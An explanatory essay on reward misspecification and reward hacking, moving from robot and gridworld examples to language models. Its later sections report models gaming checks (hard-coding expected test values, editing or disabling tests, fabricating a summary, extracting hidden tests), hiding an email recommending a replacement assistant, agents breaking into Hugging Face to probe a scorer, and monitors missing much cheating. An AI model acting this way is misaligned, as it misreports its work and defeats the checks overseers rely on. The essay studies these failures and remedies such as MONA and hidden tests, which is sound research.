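| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

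The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it can learn the wrong behaviour even though the order seems sensible. On the smaller of the two grids in the study, the food can be nine steps from the water. Suppose the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps, then gets thirsty and walks back. It earns 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.17 per step, even if it is thirsty one step in ten. The best policy under this reward is therefore to keep drinking and never eat, which scores zero on the metric.

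Only 30 per cent of participants talked about how rewards add up. One of them, Participant 23, pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would let the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. The participant's submitted reward still gave 0.5 for that condition, and with the food and water in opposite corners, the best policy was to remain hungry but not thirsty.

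Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning that a reward is tailored to one learner and works less well with others. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, and retrained agents on all of those participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), a discarded reward did clearly better than the final one with at least one algorithm. With one algorithm, a reward that participant 20 had discarded kept the agent fed for an average of about 28 steps per episode over training, compared with 0.2 for the final choice. The test left out the algorithms the participants had chosen themselves, so it can't show whether a final reward was overfitted to the participant's algorithm or was simply a worse choice.

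A designer can catch many of these faults with five tests, starting with one that requires no training at all.

### Compare returns by hand

The designer can begin by describing what the rewards add up to. In Knox's example, a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal adds up to minus the time taken. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal adds up to the number of such steps, which an agent can increase by circling, as the bicycle did.

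The next step is to write down a few trajectories, rank them by preference and check whether their returns give the same ranking. They should include a success, a failure, an agent that does nothing and an episode that ends early. Knox and four colleagues made this comparison one of eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Knox calls it the most powerful method he knows. In his example, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 when it crashes, for a return of 3. A car that stays parked gets 0, so the reward ranks crashing above staying parked.

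Published rewards have the same fault. Of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. In Min et al. (2019), a collision subtracts 10 and each step at 80 km/h adds 1, so ten steps at that speed offset a crash. In Wang et al. (2020), a collision subtracts 50, and so does running out of time. A parked car also loses reward at every step for being too slow, so it can get a higher return by crashing early than by waiting.

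A reward can put the trajectories in the right order and still encourage too much risk. To check, the designer finds the probability of success $p$ at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{idle}}.$$

Isele et al. (2018) train a car to cross an intersection with a reward of 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Suppose a crossing takes 50 steps, a crash happens after 25 and a car that never sets off reaches a time limit after 100. The returns are then 0.5, −10.25 and −1. Trying to cross and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of success $p$ is about 0.86, so a car that crashes on one attempt in seven does as well as one that waits. If the crossing is 50 metres long, that car collides about every 330 metres. Knox converts each reward's result to kilometres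 per collision in this way and compares it with the records of human drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

The calculation has to use the reward that the algorithm actually receives. Some algorithms clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to keep learning stable. If a designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision, 1 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked only when fewer than about one trip in a million ends in a collision. Clipping changes the collision penalty to −1, which raises that limit to one trip in two.

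### Vary the discount factor and the algorithm

Rewards that look right when added up may look different once the learner discounts them. Knox suggests working out how long it takes for a reward to shrink to a tenth of its value, which is $\log 0.1/\log\gamma$ steps. For a car that acts every 0.1 seconds, the results are:

| Discount factor | Time until a reward counts 10 per cent | Time until it counts 1 per cent |
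|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a collision five seconds ahead has almost no effect on what the car learns to do now. Knox recommends separate discount factors for the task and the algorithm. When defining a task that ends, he would leave out discounting, because people don't discount when they judge outcomes. The designer can then repeat the hand comparisons with the algorithm's discount factor and check whether the order changes.

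Differences between learners are harder to work out on paper. Booth and colleagues' comparison of 5,196 rewards on the same grid gives an idea of their size. They built the rewards by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1, leaving out combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water. To measure how well the rankings from different settings agreed, they used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written during the study, and tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across the six pairs.

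One of the 5,196 rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In a larger test of this reward, the agent was not hungry for between 43 and 51 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only 2 to 10 at 0.99. A designer who tested the reward only at 0.8 would not have seen this drop.

Most designers can't do thousands of training runs, but they can often retrain with one other discount factor and one other algorithm. A reward that works with only one learner may be good enough for someone who intends to keep that learner, but it is a poor basis for research that compares algorithms. If researchers remove a component from an algorithm and performance falls, the component may be valuable, or performance may have fallen because they tuned the reward with that component in place.

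### Search for the highest-scoring behaviour

A trained agent's behaviour isn't necessarily the best behaviour under its reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) uses a five-by-five teaching grid to show how misleading this difference can be. The agent starts in the top left corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the bottom right. Two squares are pits, which end the episode and normally give −10. Every other step gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95.

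Jueng suggests that students change the pit reward to 5. After 600 episodes of training, all ten agents in Jueng's test headed for a pit, and it would be natural to blame the reward. But the shortest route to the goal takes eight steps and the shortest route to a pit takes four, so with a pit reward of $R$ the two returns are

$$10\gamma^7 - 0.1\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^6) \quad\text{and}\quad R\gamma^3 - 0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2).$$

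| Pit reward | Return from the goal route | Return from the pit route | Best policy | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6.38 | −8.86 | Goal | Goal |
| 5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | Pit |
| 20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit |

Going to the goal and going to a pit earn the same return when the pit reward is 7.774. Below that, the goal earns more, so an agent that ends up in a pit hasn't learned enough. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, and with a pit reward of 5 every training episode finished there. More exploration, or starting some episodes near the goal, would be a sensible remedy. With a pit reward of 20, the pit earns more, so the reward itself is misspecified. Jueng reports first mistaking the case with a reward of 5 for reward hacking.

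The threshold depends on the discount factor. Setting the two returns equal gives

$$R = 10\gamma^4 - 0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3),$$

which is 9.6 without discounting and 3.80 at a discount factor of 0.8. A pit reward of 5 is therefore harmless at 0.95, given a good enough learner, and misspecified at 0.8.

Jueng found the best policies by value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. The task must have few enough states to list, which rules out most robots. A designer of a walking robot can instead record or script an example of the intended behaviour and compare its return with the trained agent's. If the example earns more, the reward doesn't explain why the agent failed to learn it, although a better learner might still find a third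 behaviour that earns more than both. If the agent's bad behaviour earns more, and the example is about as good as the intended behaviour can get, the reward is misspecified.

This comparison would have shown whether the A1 dived onto its head early on because the reward was flawed or because the learner hadn't yet found a way to walk. If the planner has a short horizon, the designer should also compare the two behaviours over that horizon.

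No search is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring behaviour. Researchers had used the half-cheetah as a standard test for years before Zhang et al. (2021) found that it could cartwheel. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) reports that the cartwheel beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. It makes sense to search with the strongest learner available, even if the final agent will use a weaker one.

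### Watch what the agent does

In a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II, a separate learning agent controls each unit in a small battle. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without shaping. The rewards went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the agents had control. The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over those units.

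A plot of the reward couldn't have revealed this, and a count of battles won would probably have missed it too, because handing over control was an effective way to win. The reward was reasonable, but the environment allowed a way of winning that the researchers hadn't intended. They fixed this by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer take control. They could instead have penalised the agents for crossing the boundary, but then they would have had to choose a penalty larger than anything the agents could gain by leaving.

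Watching episodes takes time, so a designer has to choose which ones to watch. The highest-scoring episodes are a good place to start, along with those from any point in training where the reward suddenly jumped.

### Track the task metric separately

An agent playing Pokémon Red has to take thousands of actions before it earns anything important, so Whidden, a programmer, rewarded it for novelty. The program stored small copies of the game's screens. At each step it compared the current screen with the stored ones, and if none was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen. The reward got the agent out of the first room, but once outside, the agent settled in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the moving elements kept combining into screens that counted as new, so the agent could earn more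 by staying there than by travelling to the next town.

The fault here was in the reward, since the game worked as its makers intended. Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold for how different a screen had to be to earn a reward. The animations then stopped earning repeated rewards, and the agent explored the rest of the map. If the threshold is too high, however, a new place that looks like an old one earns nothing.

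Recording the number of different places the agent had visited would have revealed the problem without anyone watching the game, because that number would have stopped rising while the reward continued to grow. Knox recommends keeping any shaping in a separate function and plotting the agent's return with and without it. Thirteen of the 19 driving publications in the review used shaping. Knox and his co-authors examined eight of those in detail, and none explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. Three of the eight reported performance as total reward, so a reader can't tell how much of an improvement came from better driving and how much from shaping.

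### A formal definition of reward hacking

The five tests can find faults, but passing them doesn't prove that a reward is safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues asked what a proof would require. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward that the agent receives, called the proxy, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

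$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and receives a fixed reward for each. The table lists the rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

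| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | A pair in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores above the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom score above the kitchen alone |

The designer can safely leave out the kitchen, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. Differences in value between rooms are safe to ignore only while they stay small. In both cases, the omissions must not add up to more than what remains.

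The safe rows are safe only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can clean a room on some days and not on others, the proxy in the top row becomes hackable. Under that proxy, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 60 per cent of days, earns an average of 0.6 a day. A robot that cleans the attic on half of all days and the kitchen every day earns 0.5. Their true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5, so the robot with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward.

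Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives all policies the same return. The reason is the same as for imperfect models of the dynamics, and considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help here either. But if the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently.

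A reward can be hackable without being misspecified. On the original three-by-three grid, suppose the true reward is −1 per step and a further −3 for stepping on the flowers, but the agent receives a proxy with only the −1 per step. Under the proxy, a four-step route that avoids the flowers ties with one that crosses them, so the behaviour is underdetermined. The proxy isn't misspecified, because no bad behaviour beats the intended one. However, it gives −4 to the route across the flowers and −6 to a route that avoids them but wastes two steps, while their true returns are −7 and −6. The two rewards are hackable because they rank these routes in opposite orders. Hackability takes into account every pair of policies, including policies that no trained agent would follow.

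Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A single behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no agent is likely to come across it. They conclude that a learned reward may be more useful as an aid to training than as a specification to optimise, though they add that the strictness of the definition weakens this conclusion. For someone testing a reward, the theorem is mainly a reason to concentrate on the policies a learner is likely to reach rather than look for a formal guarantee.

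### Capability thresholds

Which policies a learner is likely to reach depends on how capable it is. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) measured how capability affects the true reward. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents on each, varying the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Task | How the proxy differed from the true reward | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
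|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Too little weight on health | No | |
| Covid policy | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | |
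| Atari game | A penalty for shooting | No | |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the task where the proxy reward was average speed, the program controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and all 11 drive at 25 metres per second, their average speed is 25. If it stops and the other ten drive at 30, the average is about 27.3, so the proxy return is higher even though one car never arrives.

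Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. Phase transitions are hard to predict from tests on smaller agents. A designer who tested the speed reward only on small networks would have seen cars merging properly and might have concluded that the reward was sound. A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward doesn't rule out a transition either. In most of the cases they checked, the two were positively correlated across episodes even though optimising the proxy lowered the true reward.

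The count of five failures in nine depends on how capability is measured and what counts as the true reward. In the Atari game with too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer training did, after an initial rise. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be cost, at 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin, because some patients have to choose the cheapest treatment. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the larger network.

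If the true reward is hard to measure, a designer can still look for unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compare the actions of a new policy with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector reached 88 per cent on the Covid task, but all three scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. These scores are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

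Later evidence on capability is less systematic. Dharna and colleagues argue from anecdotes, including cases of language models exploiting tests, that designers can rely less on ordinary constraints as optimisers become more capable. One of their cases shows that more skill can also remove an exploit. OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft by imitating videos of human players, then rewarded it for obtaining useful items. A glitch in the game's recipe book can make an item appear in the inventory without the player crafting it, and the reward counted these phantom items. The agent learned to collect a phantom crafting table, but then couldn't make a pickaxe, which requires a real one.

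Another version of the agent, with extra training on the opening minutes of human games, avoided this failure. Players reliably make tables and tools in those minutes, so the researchers think this version started out better at real crafting. An agent that can already use a real table to earn later rewards loses more than it gains by taking the phantom one. Both versions had the same reward, so testing it with only one would have given the wrong idea about the other.

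## Rewarding language models for outcomes

Rewarding a language model for passing tests is much like rewarding a robot for forward speed, because both rewards depend on the result and leave the method open. The language model has more methods to choose from, though, because the text it writes can include code that alters the tests.

### A reward for checkable answers

Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a function with a set of tests. In the terms used for robots, the state is the text so far, an action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the episode ends when the response is complete. For a response $y$ to a problem $x$, the reward is

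$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker accepts } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) calls it an essential part of training reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which write out their working before they answer.

GRPO, a common algorithm for this training, has the model answer the same problem several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Every token in a response gets the same credit. If one response reaches the right number by a valid argument and another by two errors that cancel out, training reinforces both equally.

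### Three tests and two programs

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the $n$th prime number, and the checker tests whether the function returns 2 for $n = 1$, 11 for $n = 5$ and 29 for $n = 10$. One program searches for primes until it has found $n$ of them. Another does no arithmetic and returns a hard-coded copy of the correct value for each test.

| Program | Three correct tests | With a hidden fourth test (the 20th prime is 71) | If the second test wrongly expects 13 |
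|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for primes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the three expected values | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With three correct tests, the two programs earn the same reward, so the behaviour is underdetermined. A hidden test gives the real solution a higher reward. A wrong test makes the reward misspecified, because a program can earn it only by giving a wrong answer.

Even with correct tests, solving the problem and returning the expected values earn equal reward only if the model can reliably solve the problem. Suppose the model searches for primes in nine attempts, succeeding in four, and returns the expected values in a tenth. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.5, so each success scores 0.5 above average and each failure 0.5 below. The nine searches score about 0.06 below average overall, while the tenth attempt scores 0.5 above. Training therefore moves the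 model towards returning the expected values, although a correct search earns just as much. If all ten attempts had passed, every difference from the average would be zero and training on them would not change the model. Greater skill therefore reduces the advantage of returning the expected values, much as it did for the Minecraft agent that had learned to craft properly.

### Exploits learned in training

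Khalifa and colleagues built an environment in which they could count such exploits exactly. It uses the Countdown game, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance $3 \times 5 + 7 = 22$. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. During training, it receives a reward when the test passes and a small reward for formatting. A separate true reward, which the model never receives, is based on checking the expression against the original numbers and target. A response that passes the test but fails this check counts as a hack.

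The team trained eight models with this reward, and only two learned to hack. The others got better at the arithmetic. The team then tried a common preparatory step, in which a model first learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these (fewer than 200) were hacks, which the filter couldn't remove because it used the same test they exploited.

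That was enough to change the result of the later reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't hacked before, hacked in 96 per cent of its final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B had the same preparation and stayed close to zero, so the examples didn't determine the outcome on their own. They did influence the kind of hack. The prepared Qwen model disabled the check in the test file, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned from the reward alone changed the target to a number it could reach. A language model's earlier training affects which exploits it tries, much as a robot's first random movements affect which manoeuvres it can plan.

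Lack of skill doesn't explain all of the reward hacking. Some models began hacking when their arithmetic stopped improving, but Khalifa and colleagues report that others switched to it from correct solutions they had already been producing.

### The same habits at deployment

Once a model is in use, its developers normally stop updating it after each answer, so an exploit brings it no reward. A model that still cheats does so out of habit from training, in response to its instructions, or both. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures this behaviour in eight settings, three of which involve coding if data entry at a command line is included.

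| Setting | What counts as gaming the specification |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose file is empty |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including an incorrect one |
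| Hard coding problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer after reading that it will score highly |
| Multiple choice, actions | Choosing an unwanted action because it earns high reward |

In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the program that would check its work, found that the program tested only the format, and made up a summary in that format. Every model tested gamed the specification in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models did so least often.

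To see whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the team compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair made up of a model before and after such training. The later model gamed the specification more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 43 per cent in the non-coding settings and by 301 per cent in the coding settings, which most resemble the problems used in training.

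Part of that rise probably reflects greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers had no access to the training runs of the leading commercial models, so they couldn't tell whether those models had been rewarded for similar exploits or had picked up a more general style of reasoning. Anthropic, however, has attributed Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of special-casing tests partly to rewards it received for doing so in training.

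### Tests that a correct program fails

When the tests are correct, a pass doesn't show whether the model solved the problem or exploited the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore uses tests that are wrong on purpose, like the one that expects 13 as the fifth prime. Its problems come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software. One version changes a single expected value, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The instructions tell the model to follow the written description when it conflicts with the tests, so any pass is an exploit and the ideal score is zero.

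The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. GPT-5's results depended heavily on the task and the wording of the instructions.

| Problems | Set-up | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one value changed | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 66% |
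| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions and an option to abort | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one value changed | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 92% |

Under the loosest instructions, the model has to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which is impossible, so some of that 92 per cent may reflect confusion about what the user wanted. Confusion is less likely to explain the 76 per cent, because under the strict instructions the model is supposed to stop and explain if it finds a flawed test. Some methods were also elaborate, such as writing a program that returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or one that counts how often the test has called it and changes its answer accordingly.

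These rates measure how often models cheat when an honest program can't pass, not how often the same models would cheat on a problem they could solve, where honest and cheating programs earn the same reward.

### Scoring a model that cheats

Exploits also make a model's capability hard to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

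The treatment of such attempts matters. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 40% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
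| Counts as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first treatment is METR's usual one. It can understate what a model is able to do, because a model that cheats might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The highest figure is an extrapolation far beyond the tests, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the longest tasks at about a day of human work. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

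Agents can target the scoring system itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Some exploits need preparation. If a model writes the tests and then the program, it can make the second job easier by doing the first one badly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such plans. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and training works as follows:

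1. The agent takes one step. For a language model, this can be a whole response, such as a set of tests.
2. The environment gives an immediate reward $r^I$, if there is one.
3. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the step is likely to be later on. The overseer must not base this judgement on what actually happens next. The result is a second reward, the approval $r^A$.
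4. The learning algorithm adjusts that step using only these two rewards. Nothing earned later counts towards it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the whole return that follows it. MONA chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t).$$

This is the same as setting the discount factor to zero, except that the foresight now comes from the overseer's judgement. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer at the time.

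In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the reward, this score counted for a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passed. The model would therefore earn more reward by writing ten copies of one trivial test and passing them all than by writing ten varied tests and passing seven.

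| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| One trivial test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training rewards the model for writing trivial tests. In one case, the model had to write a function that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Because of a small penalty for length, this earned slightly more reward than actual sorting would have. With MONA, the model earned less of the measured reward but did much better on tests the researchers had held back.

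With my invented figures, MONA doesn't reward varied tests either. It replaces a misspecified reward with an underdetermined one, so the tests the model writes depend on its existing habits. This worked here because the model already tended to write reasonable tests. If it had tended to write trivial ones, training would have done little to change that unless the overseer had also judged how much the tests covered.

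### Loans and a blocked camera

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Another model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a decision that matched the record and −1 for one that didn't. In the records, every Welsh applicant had been accepted and every English one rejected, while finances predicted the decision only 70 per cent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore get a reward of at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ on average.

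With ordinary training, the model earned more than that and rarely triggered the penalty. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationality, its decisions changed. The model trained with MONA stayed near 0.4, and switching the nationality did not change its decisions.

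The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted one box in the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected it there. The agent could push in both boxes if it first blocked the camera with one of them. If the intended behaviour takes 6 steps and the exploit takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 for the intended behaviour and 1.80 for the exploit, so the reward is misspecified over a full episode.

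Because the grid was small, Farquhar and colleagues could compute the agent's behaviour exactly for every optimisation horizon, from one step to the whole episode. With good approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. They also started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training it with MONA removed this behaviour.

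### Foresight from an overseer

A short horizon was a defect in the hopper's planner because it made the planner ignore most of the consequences of a fall. MONA uses a short horizon as a safeguard, since an agent that gains nothing from later rewards has no incentive to prepare an exploit. But ignoring later consequences has a similar drawback here. When Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval in the camera experiment, agents with very short horizons couldn't complete the task at all.

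Approval serves the same purpose as the terminal value that fixed the hopper's problem. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

One important difference is that a robot can learn its terminal value from experience. In the camera experiment, a value learned that way would be high for a blocked camera, because two rewards tend to follow. Approval based on that value would then bring the exploit back. Something similar happened in the loan experiment when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The summaries soon contained hints about nationality again, and the copy picked up on them.

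The overseer therefore has to base approval on a judgement about the plan. At the safest extreme, the overseer asks whether a step would help the overseer finish the task without the agent. This rules out anything the overseer couldn't do. In the experiments, the overseer mostly applied a looser test and judged how useful the step would be if the agent carried on. At the other extreme, the overseer watches what happens and adds up the reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

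The judgement needn't be perfect. With noisy approval in the camera experiment, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which it did well without cheating. Very noisy approval was worse than none for avoiding the exploit.

The same restriction also reduces capability. AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised the experts, so an expert overseer would probably have rated it poorly, and an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for later systems whose plans nobody could check. In January 2025, they didn't recommend it for existing systems, whose exploits people could usually notice and correct.

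MONA also doesn't help with the three prime-number tests, because returning the expected values takes a single response, which is rewarded at once. The overseer would have to recognise the trick and mark it down. An agent can also gain by making a poor step look good to the overseer, because approval is part of its immediate reward.

### Hidden tests and permission to stop

The most direct remedy for exploits within one response is a better test. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original problems because they could no longer consult the tests while they worked. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored performance on the original problems. Read-only access worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't prevent a program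 from returning the tests' expected values.

A designer can combine the two by showing the model a few tests and basing the reward on hidden ones. This assumes that the model can't find the hidden tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions show that a capable model may find them. Feedback can also reveal them. If the checker reports the expected value after each failure, a model with ten submissions can collect hidden values one at a time.

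Another option is to let the model give up. When Zhong and colleagues told models to flag a faulty task for a person, OpenAI's o3 cheated on 12 per cent of the contradictory SWE-bench tests, down from 49 per cent. GPT-5's rate fell about as steeply, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also had mixed results. Letting models skip an impossible task cut invented answers in data entry to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 per cent, but it helped less on the coding problems. Forbidding the particular exploit in each setting nearly eliminated invalid sales but had only a small effect on the coding exploits. In practice, a designer would rarely know which exploit to forbid.

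These are changes to a finished model's instructions. In training, the designer must also reward stopping, not just permit it. If stopping earns 0 and an undetected exploit earns 1, the model will learn not to stop. If stopping earns 0.3, the model will also stop on problems it could solve honestly one time in five. The designer could instead reward stopping only on tasks known to be faulty, but someone would have to find or create those tasks.

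### Judging the process

Rewarding a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer may not stop it from exploiting the reward. In the first MONA experiment, ordinary training used exactly the same step-by-step scores as MONA and still produced trivial tests. As long as later rewards also reinforce earlier steps, the agent learns steps that look good to the judge and lead to a high final reward.

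The judge may also miss the exploit. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models that monitored other models' work caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on the more complicated SWE-bench. Suppose a monitor catches half of all exploits, and an exploit earns 0 if caught and 1 if missed. Cheating then earns 0.5 on average, more than honest work earns on any problem that the model solves less than half the time. A penalty of 1 for each exploit caught would bring the average down to 0, but training would still strengthen the exploits that the monitor misses.

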